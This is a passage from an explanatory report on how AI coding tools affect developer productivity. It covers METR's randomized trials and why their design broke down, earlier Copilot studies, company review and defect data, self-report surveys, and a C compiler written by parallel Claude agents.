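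Using the forecasts does not bias the result, since the developers made them before they knew each task's random assignment. Difficulty seems to explain most of the correction, based on a rough check: dividing the raw ratio of 1.34 by the forecast ratio of 1.09 gives about 1.22, or +22%. The remaining difference may come from the logarithms, which give a few very long tasks less influence than an ordinary average does.

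METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39% for the change in completion time with AI. A job that takes 100 minutes without AI would take between 102 and 139 minutes with it. An increase at the low end would hardly matter, but one at the high end would add several hours to a developer's week.

### The gap between felt and measured speed

METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. It gave them a description of the design and the repositories and offered each up to $50 or $100 for an accurate prediction.

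| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

After weeks of experience, the developers lowered their estimate of the time AI saved them by only four percentage points. They thought a job that would take 100 minutes without AI took 80 minutes with it, but the measured time was 119 minutes.

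This gap is better supported than the slowdown. In a post about presenting the findings, METR (2025) says it considered making the gap its headline, partly because it expected the gap to hold in more settings. On the logarithmic scale, the confidence interval implies a standard error (the typical size of chance error) of about 0.08. An effect of zero is a little over two standard errors from the estimate, whereas the developers' own figure of −20% is about five away. Chance could plausibly produce a small slowdown where none exists, but it is very unlikely to turn a real 20% saving into this result.

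The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for AI tasks and 0.59 for the rest, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time. But they overestimated how much it would help across all kinds of tasks.

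The error is easier to understand because developers who finish a task with AI know how long it took, but have to guess how long it would have taken without AI. Nothing in ordinary work corrects a wrong guess. When a company surveys its programmers about time saved, their answers rely on these guesses.

Nobody has fully explained why the guesses were so far off. Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker, acknowledges in IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not settle the question.

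### Where the time went

To see how AI changed the work, METR had people label 143 hours of screen recordings, about 29% of the developers' total hours. The labels cover 27 activities, such as writing code, reading documentation or waiting for an AI answer. METR then removed recordings with technical faults, cheating or large mismatches with the reported times, which left 84 hours from 74 tasks.

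When AI was allowed, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and instead wrote prompts, waited for answers and checked the output. They were also idle for somewhat more of the time, with nothing happening on the screen.

Developers spent about 9% of their time on AI tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and about 4% waiting for it. On a 119-minute task, that is about 15 minutes, less than the 19 minutes that AI added. Prompting, idle time or other work must account for the rest. This estimate is rough because METR gave priority to shorter recordings and the labelled tasks may not be typical.

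In *Using AI in the development of stdlib*, Philipp Burckhardt describes the same pattern as a participant in the study. Burckhardt works on stdlib and had used AI tools for years. At the end of the study, Burckhardt estimated a gain of 20% to 30% from AI, but later accepted that it might have helped less or even hindered the work.

AI was useful for small things that Burckhardt had forgotten or never learned. For scripts to automate the project's testing, for example, the agent supplied the syntax for a command-line tool that Burckhardt rarely uses, which saved a few minutes of reading the manual. Results on larger tasks varied. The agent wrote one rule for checking the project's coding style almost perfectly on the first attempt, but kept failing to fix a bug in another despite repeated prompts. Burckhardt thinks it would have been better to throw that code away and start again.

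Burckhardt also suggests a reason for the misjudgment. Watching an agent build a working tool in seconds is memorable, while the time lost to corrections and waits comes in pieces too small to stand out. This fits the recordings, in which the time spent on AI is spread over several activities, but neither the recordings nor one person's recollection can show that memory caused the misjudgment.

### Five likely causes of the slowdown

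Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. They used surveys, interviews, recordings and comparisons between groups of tasks. They warn that this evidence is only suggestive, because the trial, with 246 tasks, was too small to give reliable results for subsets. Comparing enough subsets will also produce some differences by chance.

The developers' over-optimism explains how a slowdown could last. Nobody had to use AI, so a developer who noticed that it was wasting time could have stopped, and the effect should have been no worse than zero. The developers kept using it because they thought it was helping. Over-optimism does not explain why AI slowed them down in the first place.

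AI slowed the developers down partly because they knew their projects very well. In the second half of the trial, they rated how familiar each task was and how much reference material they would need. The slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best and on those they could do from memory. One developer, who had never worked with Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone changes the code, thought AI had saved three hours. Another, who maintained a very specialized part of a project, saw no way for an agent to do better. METR had seen with its outside contractors that newcomers to a project are much slower than its maintainers. An AI tool that works about as well as a newcomer would therefore help another newcomer far more than it would help a maintainer.

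The size of the projects made the work harder for the AI. Developers reported that it edited unrelated parts of a file or introduced as many errors as it fixed during a large reorganization of the code. The trial did not compare large projects with small ones, so METR relied on these comments and on earlier studies that had found gains with simpler code.

The AI was also unreliable. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. All said they had to modify AI code, 56% often made major changes, and three quarters read every line. In *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*, Rogelberg (2026) quotes Rush as saying that most participants saw impressive work from AI but had to spend a lot of time making it fit the project.

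A useful tool can still slow developers down overall, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each suggestion takes ten minutes of prompting, waiting and checking, and a good one saves 20 minutes of programming. If the developer accepts 44% of suggestions, the average saving is just under nine minutes, so the developer loses about a minute per suggestion. At an acceptance rate of 60%, the developer would gain two minutes per suggestion, so a moderate improvement in reliability could turn a slowdown into a speedup.

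Finally, the AI lacked information that the developers had never written down. One developer gave the example of an odd line of code that had to stay because older data depended on it. Explaining every such case to the AI would itself take time.

Familiarity, project size and unwritten knowledge usually go together. All three are present when someone has spent years on a large, old project, so this trial cannot show how much each contributes. Separating their effects would require a comparison, such as having newcomers and maintainers do the same tasks in the same repository.

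### How METR tested the other explanations

METR found evidence against six other explanations for the slowdown and could not decide on ten more. For several of these checks, it recalculated the slowdown with different data or assumptions.

| Check | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | +19% |
| Leaving out 25 early tasks randomized by another method | +20% |
| Only developers with no accidentally unfinished tasks | +21% |
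| Only developers who used comparable code editors with and without AI | +24% |
| Extreme assumptions about later changes to work not yet reviewed | +14% to +23% |

METR checked whether unfinished tasks could have biased the results. Developers who expected AI to help might have skipped hard tasks when they couldn't use it, which would have made the remaining no-AI tasks easier. They failed to finish seven no-AI tasks and six AI tasks. They also dropped 24 tasks on purpose, most often because the work proved too hard. They told METR that the ban on AI was not the reason, and METR found no sign of bias when it reviewed these tasks.

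The estimates for subsets are unstable, however, because the sample is small and removing a few people can change the result substantially. When METR removed only the developers who had failed to finish a no-AI task, the slowdown rose to 42%, but nothing suggests that this figure is more accurate than the others.

Rule-breaking does not explain the result either, because METR found AI use in only 3 of 54 labelled recordings where it had banned AI, and at least one of these cases looked accidental. Where METR had allowed AI, the developers did not use it in about 16% of the recordings. They mostly used models that were among the best available at the time, although they completed most tasks in February and March, before several stronger models came out.

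The trial left open whether the extra time on AI tasks led to better work. Developers using AI may have added features or tests that they would otherwise have left out. On AI tasks, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast, but the difference could be due to chance, and longer code does not always do more. Developers who thought AI had widened the scope of their work slowed down less than the others, which counts against wider scope as an explanation for the slowdown. But they were judging their own scope, and the trial had shown that developers' judgments of AI could be unreliable.

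The developers may also have preferred easier work to faster work. Some said that using AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. The trial measured time, so it cannot show whether any reduction in effort was worth the longer hours.

METR also could not tell whether a better setup would have changed the result. Cursor normally has a model write a few thousand tokens. A more expensive system could run many attempts in parallel and choose the best one, but no developer in the trial used such a system.

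### The main objections

The sample of sixteen developers is small, but METR partly made up for this by having every developer work both with and without AI. Differences in skill between developers therefore matter much less than they would if one group had used AI and another had not. About three quarters of the developers were slower with AI. Becker and colleagues calculated the confidence interval in several ways, and most gave similar results. However, a method that allows for chance in which developers took part gave a somewhat wider interval, which could include zero because the main interval already begins at +2%. The sample is also too narrow to represent programmers in general, and METR does not claim otherwise.

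Critics also blame the slowdown on inexperience with Cursor. Rogelberg's article overstates this by describing the tools as brand new to the participants. Almost all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, most of them for tens or hundreds of hours, and 44% had used Cursor. Those with Cursor experience slowed down about as much as those without. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made no clear difference to the result, though it should have if they had been learning quickly. The expert forecasters predicted large time savings even though METR had told them that only 25% of the developers knew Cursor.

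METR's data do not rule out that much longer practice helps. At first, the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that skilled users benefit. After METR published the paper online, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, reported a mistake in their survey answers and said they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. With both included, the estimated effect for this group is close to zero. Two people are too few to show what experts can do, but the trial no longer offers good evidence that experience turns the slowdown into a speedup.

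Another objection is that the developers used AI too much because they knew they were in a study of AI. Several told METR that this sometimes happened, and Burckhardt admits to being overeager. METR compared developers who said they had used AI normally with those who had experimented or used it as much as possible. The paper is inconsistent about the result, describing a greater slowdown among the experimenters and heavy users in a figure caption but similar slowdowns in its summary of factors. METR classes the question as unresolved, which seems right. If overuse did matter, the 19% slowdown would overstate the harm from normal use.

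The developers also chose the order of their tasks after METR had randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. If they did the no-AI tasks when they were fresh and left the AI tasks for the evening, tiredness could be mistaken for an effect of AI. Nobody reported doing this, but METR could not observe how they planned their days and does not rule it out. Randomizing the order too would have removed the problem but made the work less natural.

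Developers recorded their own hours, and some might have done so differently when they used AI. METR therefore repeated the analysis using the length of the screen recordings and found a 25% slowdown, compared with 24% from the reported times on the same tasks. The developers had recorded their hours consistently, even though they were wrong about how much time AI had saved them.

Another limitation, according to Burckhardt, is that recording the screen and tracking time for one task kept developers in "supervision mode", watching the agent when they could have been doing something else. METR did let people work on several tasks at a time, but the setup did not encourage it. Burckhardt has since switched to Claude Code and gives it tasks to do in the background. The 2025 result is a poor guide to that way of working, because when a developer reviews one change while an agent writes another,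 the time each task takes no longer equals the time the developer spends on it.

People who depended heavily on AI may also have been less willing to join a trial that banned it for half their tasks. METR heard no such reluctance during recruitment in 2025, but it became a serious problem in the later experiment.

These objections do not invalidate the basic measurement. AI probably slowed these developers down on these projects and with these tools, although the size of the slowdown is much less certain. It almost certainly did not save them as much time as they thought.

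### Why earlier studies found gains

Most earlier studies of coding assistants had found that AI made programmers faster. The best-known figure comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). In 2022 they recruited 95 freelance programmers, asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and randomly assigned some to use GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a reduction of 56% (confidence interval 21% to 89%).

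The task in the Copilot study differed greatly from METR's. It was short and started from a small skeleton of code, and the programmers succeeded once their code passed 12 automatic tests, which they could see. No maintainer had to accept the result. Becker and colleagues add that a basic web server probably resembles many examples in the model's training data. The average times cover only the people who finished, 35 in each group. Several of the Copilot study's researchers worked for GitHub or its owner Microsoft, which sell Copilot.

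Peng and colleagues also asked participants how much Copilot had helped them or, for those without it, would have helped. On average they estimated a 35% gain in productivity, which was less than the measured gain. So programmers do not always exaggerate the benefits of AI. Their estimates were far from the measured effect in both studies, but in opposite directions, so correcting for one group's error would have made the other group's estimates worse.

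A more realistic task produced a smaller gain. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) asked 96 Google engineers to add a message-logging service to the company's own systems, starting from ten files and 474 lines of code. Engineers with AI were about 21% faster, though the confidence interval was wide. The engineers knew Google's tools but had never seen this code, so they had to search and read before writing, whereas METR's developers usually knew where to look already. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, notes that every study of a broader group since Peng and colleagues' has found a smaller gain than theirs.

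*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomized trials that measured the output of 4,867 developers doing their normal work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies gave some developers access to Copilot earlier than others. Those who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10 percentage points (a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%).

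The result is imprecise even with so many people. The estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was distinguishable from zero on its own. Many developers did not take up the tool. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and reminders raised this to about 43%. The 26% is therefore the estimated gain for people who adopted Copilot because they were offered it, and the average gain across everyone with access was smaller.

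If each pull request contained the same amount of work, completing 26% more of them would mean spending about 21% less time on each. But a programmer can split one change into two pull requests and appear twice as productive. Cui and colleagues reply that each company's habits keep the size of pull requests fairly stable. They also found no sign of lower quality at Microsoft, where reviewers approved a larger share of the requests. At Accenture, however, a smaller share of software builds succeeded. Neither measure shows directly whether pull requests still contained as much work as before.

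Other studies counted lines of code, which AI can inflate more easily. When allowed to use AI, METR's developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour but took 19% longer, so they wrote roughly 24% more code per hour worked. The increase in code could be due to chance, but a researcher who counted lines would have reported a gain where METR found a slowdown.

The studies' results may also differ because AI really does help some developers more than others. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers, and Peng and colleagues saw signs of the same pattern. Copilot in 2022 and 2023 was far weaker than the tools METR tested, so better technology cannot explain why the earlier studies found gains and METR did not. A more likely reason is that METR's developers already knew their own code well, which would also explain why a company might see gains among its new recruits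 but none among its most senior programmers.

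## METR's follow-up and why the experiment stopped working

In August 2025 METR began a second trial to test whether newer tools still slowed experienced developers down. This time the developers were somewhat faster with AI on average, but METR concluded that its data were too unreliable to show by how much. The trial required developers to do some of their work without AI, and people willing to do that had become hard to find.

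The follow-up covered 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The developers had a median of ten years' experience. As before, METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. By then, many open-source developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR paid participants $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

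### Two estimates that both include zero

The ten returning developers took 18% less time on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Those posts left out the new recruits, the confidence interval and METR's warning. They also got the arithmetic wrong, because a developer who needs 18% less time per task completes 22% more tasks per hour.

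The evidence that something changed between the trials is stronger than the evidence that AI saved time in the second one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI in the first trial and 18% less time with AI for the returning developers in the follow-up. If the two estimates are independent, the gap between them is a little over two standard errors, while the returning developers' speedup is about 1.4 standard errors from zero. The comparison is imperfect because only 10 of the original 16 developers came back.

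Results can also change between trials for reasons other than better AI. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* assumed that the effect of AI varies between groups as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, repeats of METR's first trial could produce anything from a 55% time saving to a 193% slowdown without any progress in AI. Using the same people again removes some of this variation, but 47 of the 57 developers in the follow-up were new.

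### Why METR distrusted its own data

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in February, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, why they no longer trusted the estimates. The main reason was that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. One developer from the first trial was torn between wanting to help and liking AI too much to give it up. The developers who refuse for this reason probably gain the most from AI, or at least expect to.

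Those who joined also chose their tasks with the coin flip in mind. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

The pay cut probably made both problems worse. The extra 18 hours on such a task would have earned the developer $2,700 at the old rate of $150 an hour, compared with $900 at the new rate. METR concluded from its interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI mattered more than pay. The experiment cannot confirm this because both changed at the same time.

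Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were mainly hard ones, AI looks less useful in the results than it is.

The recorded times also became less reliable, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 20 minutes on instructions and checking, and 40 minutes on other work while the agent runs. Recording the full hour would show no saving, but recording only the 20 minutes would show a saving of two thirds.

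Finally, some developers told METR that the quality of their work, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they had AI. Comparing only completion times doesn't account for these differences.

METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the benefit and thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The missing people and tasks support this view, but the timing and quality problems could distort the result in either direction. METR describes the data as very weak evidence about the size of the change.

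### How held-back tasks can hide a speedup

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. A developer has 100 tasks. AI barely helps with 70 of them, cutting the time for each from 2 hours to 1.8 hours. It cuts the time for each of the other 30 from 4 hours to 1 hour.

| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change in completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 tasks where AI helps a little | 140 | 126 | −10% |
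| 30 tasks where AI helps a lot | 120 | 30 | −75% |
| All 100 tasks | 260 | 156 | −40% |

If the developer holds back the 30 tasks, the study measures a saving of 10% when the true figure is 40%. Randomization does not correct this error, because it makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that enter the study. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the true figure.

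The example is deliberately extreme. METR reported the share of developers who held back some tasks, but not the share of tasks they held back. It believes a minority of tasks was affected. If the developer submits half of the 30 tasks, the measured saving is about 30%, which is much closer to the true figure.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data to look for signs of this pattern. Across all developers, tasks took 6% less time with AI. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Estimated savings also varied by developer, up to 25%.

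This fits METR's explanation, since developers would hold back the tasks on which they expected large savings. But the evidence is weak, because TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks, chose one that gave a large difference, and did not calculate how much of it could be due to chance.

TFD also made a rough adjustment for the missing data, assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled those in the study that gained the most. This gave a time saving of about 20%. TFD doesn't offer this as a best guess, and the true figure could well be higher or lower. The study's best cases may be a poor guide to the missing ones, because a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without it is a saving of 90%, far more than anything TFD estimated from the study's data.

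### Six possible replacements

METR listed six other ways to study productivity. Each avoids some of the trial's problems but has drawbacks of its own.

| Design | What it improves | What it worsens or leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | More people accept work without AI | Higher cost per hour, and less chance to observe long projects |
| Observing ordinary use, for example through transcripts | Nobody has to give up AI | No comparison group, and no record of work done without AI |
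| Questionnaires | Cheap, and can cover the value of work as well as its speed | Depends on people's guesses about work without AI |
| Fixed tasks set by the researchers | Developers cannot hold tasks back | Developers no longer work on projects they know |
| Tests of agents working alone | No human control group needed | Leaves out the time people spend instructing and checking |
| Randomizing developers instead of tasks | Less reason to pick tasks with the coin flip in mind | More refusals, and less precise results |

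Randomizing developers would make refusals worse because half the participants would have to give up AI completely. It would also lose the main strength of METR's trials, in which each developer worked both with and without AI. If developers' average times typically vary by about 50%, splitting 57 people into two groups would leave a margin of error of about 25% in either direction, so a real saving of 18% could easily go undetected. The 50% figure is invented but modest.

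Fixed tasks solve the selection problem more neatly, but they remove the developers' long familiarity with their own projects, which METR wanted to study, and tasks that are new to everyone favour AI.

Anthropic ran a small trial of this kind, published in January 2026 and described in *Vibe Coding*. The company gave 52 mostly junior engineers exercises with a Python library and let some of them use AI. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, but scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz about the work they had just done. Because everyone did the same exercises, Anthropic could compare how much they had understood, which would be very hard if each person chose their own work.

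METR appears not to have run another trial with a no-AI group since the follow-up. METR's *Notes*, its list of shorter research updates, includes none up to mid-November 2026. At the end of that month, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot that avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for training a model. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, or the newer Claude Fable 5.

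Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. METR counted only the hours in which a person was active, which reduces the problem of background agents. However, the pilot used a single task and measured only the difference between two models. Researchers could compare each new model with the one before and multiply the gains, but they would still need one comparison with unaided work to learn how much time AI saves overall.

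*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes to fill that gap with estimates. Researchers would choose tasks such as writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, estimate how long each would take a person without AI (80 hours for the interpreter), and time people doing them with the latest agent. Fifty tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost roughly $10,000 per new model, or perhaps ten times as much with specialists. This is affordable, but the result depends on accurate estimates. If the interpreter would actually take 40 hours without AI, the calculated gain is twice what it should be.

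### Transcripts of METR's own staff

METR had already tried estimating unaided time in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR technical staff produced in January. A language model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, measured by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message.

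The staff appeared to work between 1.5 and 13 times as fast, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain. The language model's time estimates were usually longer than the staff's own, and typically differed from human estimates by a factor of two to three. The staff are also specialists who would finish many of these tasks sooner than a typical engineer. Measuring time by typed messages may inflate the result further, since someone who reads an agent's code for half an hour without typing could appear to have done no work.

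The transcripts also leave out everything people do without Claude Code. A researcher who codes four times as fast for four hours and spends the other four in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, or 2.5 times the usual amount. This assumes that the extra work was worth doing. METR examined eight code changes in detail and found that the staff member would not have made three or four of them without AI. Those changes made up almost half of the estimated hours.

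The person with the largest gain had more than two main agents running on average, while the others mostly used one at a time. METR's trials did not encourage running several agents at once, so they may have missed its benefit. But with only seven people, METR cannot tell whether running several agents made this person faster or whether this person had more work that was easy to divide.

### What 349 technical workers reported

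METR tried questionnaires on a larger scale. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 people, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It published the results in May as *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*.

The survey separated speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, from value, meaning how much more useful a person's work has become to them, their team or their managers. METR had discussed this difference a few days earlier in *Task Substitution and Uplift*, which measures AI's effect separately on the tasks people did before they had it, the tasks they choose once they have it, and the value of their work.

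An example shows why the measures differ. Suppose a researcher spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. AI does not affect the other 36 hours of ordinary work. By the speed measure, the researcher did 156 hours of work in 40, or 3.9 times as much. But they would never have built the website without AI, and if it matters little to the project, the value of the week's work has hardly changed.

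METR asked respondents about value in three ways: how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have delivered without AI. The median gains in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median gain in speed was 3 times, equivalent to a 67% cut in completion time. When METR used the same wording for each year, respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027.

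There are good reasons to doubt these figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. Their answers were also somewhat inconsistent. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should have delivered half its value in one month, but answers to the two questions differed noticeably. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suspects they adjusted their answers because they knew how far developers had overestimated AI in its first trial, but they may also have overcorrected or do different work.

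METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the public work of only two, and it was confident that both had exaggerated.

Developers in METR's first trial believed they were working about 1.5 times as fast as measurements showed. Dividing the survey's figure of 3 times by the same factor would give 2 times. But no study has checked whether people still misjudge AI's effect by the same amount, and the tools have changed a lot since then.

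The median survey respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR calls this weak evidence, partly because most of the benefit of an employee's AI goes to the employer. OpenAI instead asked its researchers how much of the employer's resources they would trade to keep coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of the team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Nobody had to give anything up, and OpenAI sells these agents.

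Staff at AI companies sometimes report even larger gains. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal research in autumn 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive. Over the previous year, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the staff's estimates very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought in informal Slack polls and because faster individuals do not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

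### Company records of code, reviews and defects

METR's trials timed the developer who wrote the code, but not the colleague who reviewed it. Companies that sell software for monitoring engineering teams have records of both. According to *Vibe Coding*, one such company, Faros AI, reported in September 2025 that developers completed 21% more tasks while review time rose by 91%. By May 2026, when its data covered 22,000 developers, completed tasks were up 34%, review time 441% and bugs per developer 54%. These figures imply about 15% more bugs per task, so part of the rise in bugs per developer reflects the larger number of tasks completed.

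Longer reviews can cancel out the time saved writing code. Suppose a change takes five hours to write and one hour to review. Cutting the writing time by 18%, as for METR's returning developers, saves 54 minutes, but a 91% increase in review time adds 55 minutes. This assumes that the extra review time is all work, although some of it may be time the code spends waiting for a reviewer.

Two other companies found signs of lower quality. CodeRabbit examined 470 open-source pull requests and counted an average of 10.8 problems in those with AI-written code, compared with 6.5 in the others. It had to infer which ones involved AI from the listed co-authors. GitClear analysed 153 million changed lines from 2021 to 2024 and found that reorganization of existing code fell from 25% of changes to under 10%, while duplicated code rose about fourfold.

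All three companies gain from such findings because they sell products for the problems they report. CodeRabbit sells automated code review, and Faros and GitClear sell tools for measuring engineering work. GitLab has a similar interest. Kim's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that 85% of the 1,528 software professionals GitLab surveyed agreed that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and validating it. A GitLab executive told Kim that companies should invest in infrastructure for agents, which GitLab sells.

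More independent research also finds a bottleneck in review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from about 700 customers of Jellyfish, another seller of engineering analytics. Jellyfish supplied the data and checked the paper for confidential information, but did not review its scientific content. Chen and Stratton compared companies that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. This comparison is weaker than randomization because it assumes the companies would otherwise have developed in similar ways.

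After companies adopted agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of finished work items did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers asked for changes more often. Chen and Stratton also checked whether the work items had become larger, which would have hidden a gain, and found no sign of it.

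Kim also describes a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School, in which the gap between code and finished software was even wider. Agents that write code alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but software releases by only 20%.

These results cast doubt on estimates based on the amount of code. Anthropic reported that in spring 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. At METR, Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, a conclusion that some colleagues dispute. Kwa had to assume that each line was as good and as concise as before. The developers on GitHub also wrote about eight times as many lines but released only a fifth more software.

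## Whole projects handed to agents: software builds and professional research

METR's developers chose each task and checked what the AI produced. In early 2026 Anthropic and Cursor, which makes the code editor that METR's developers used, gave agents entire software projects and let them run for days or weeks. The agents built far more than their time horizons suggested. Later in the year, the research group Epoch AI gave stronger models some of its own staff's work, and none did any task well enough. Much of the difference probably comes from how the work could be checked. A program can test most of what a compiler has to do, but Epoch's staff had to judge the models' charts and reports by hand.

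### A C compiler for $20,000

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a processor can run. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the C programming language from scratch, without internet access. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the agents worked for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions, and produced about 100,000 lines of code in the language Rust. The project cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session and 20 cents a line.

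The compiler can build a working version of the Linux 6.9 operating system kernel for three processor families. It also compiles the database SQLite, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including the "torture tests" for the free compiler GCC.

METR's time-horizon curve describes one agent making one attempt, but Carlini's agents could try each part of the job as often as they needed. This helps explain why Opus 4.6 got much further than the popular reading of its time horizon, which METR put at 12 hours, would suggest. A programmer who finishes 100 lines a day would need 1,000 working days, or 8,000 hours, to write a program of this size. With the slope used earlier for o3, METR's curve would give a model with a 12-hour horizon a chance of less than 1% on a task that long.

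No agent was in charge. Each ran in an endless loop, though one accidentally shut down the program that kept it running. An agent started each session with no memory of earlier ones, read the project's progress notes, and picked a problem. It claimed the problem by creating a small text file, so that no other agent would work on it. When it had finished, it merged its code with the others' and a new session began.

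Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Some of this work made up for the agents' weaknesses. Claude can't tell how much time has passed and would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that runs a random 1% or 10% of them. The tests printed only a few lines, because long output would fill the context window. Near the end, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so Carlini set up automatic checks to block such changes.

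The agents got stuck when they reached Linux. Until then, each could work on a different failing test or small program, but Linux was a single huge task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A new test compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the result worked, the fault was outside that selection. If it failed, the test recompiled some of the selected files with GCC and tried again. Halving the number of possible files each time finds one faulty file among 1,000 in about ten builds. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files failed only in combination, and finding them required another method.

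The "Almost" in the headline of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is therefore warranted. The $20,000 covers use of the model but not the time of Carlini and the colleagues who helped. Carlini still puts the total at a fraction of what writing the compiler personally would have cost.

### What the compiler could not do

When an ordinary PC starts Linux, the processor first runs in an old 16-bit mode. Linux allows 32 kilobytes of code for this stage, and Claude's compiler produced more than 60. The agents never solved the problem, so the compiler calls GCC for that part. The agents also wrote an assembler and a linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program. These still had bugs, so Carlini used GCC's versions for the demonstration.

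Claude's compiler, even with all its optimizations on, produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all of its optimizations off. Carlini judges the compiler's Rust code reasonable but far below an expert's. He tried hard to fix several of these faults, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked, and the project seemed close to the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do.

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the C compiler Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). Lattner argued that AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and long-term care of software more important. He also expects AI to take over much of the rewriting and translation of existing programs. Writing a new C compiler is close to that work, because programmers have been writing C compilers for about 50 years. Claude could not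 look anything up, but its training data probably included the source code of several C compilers.

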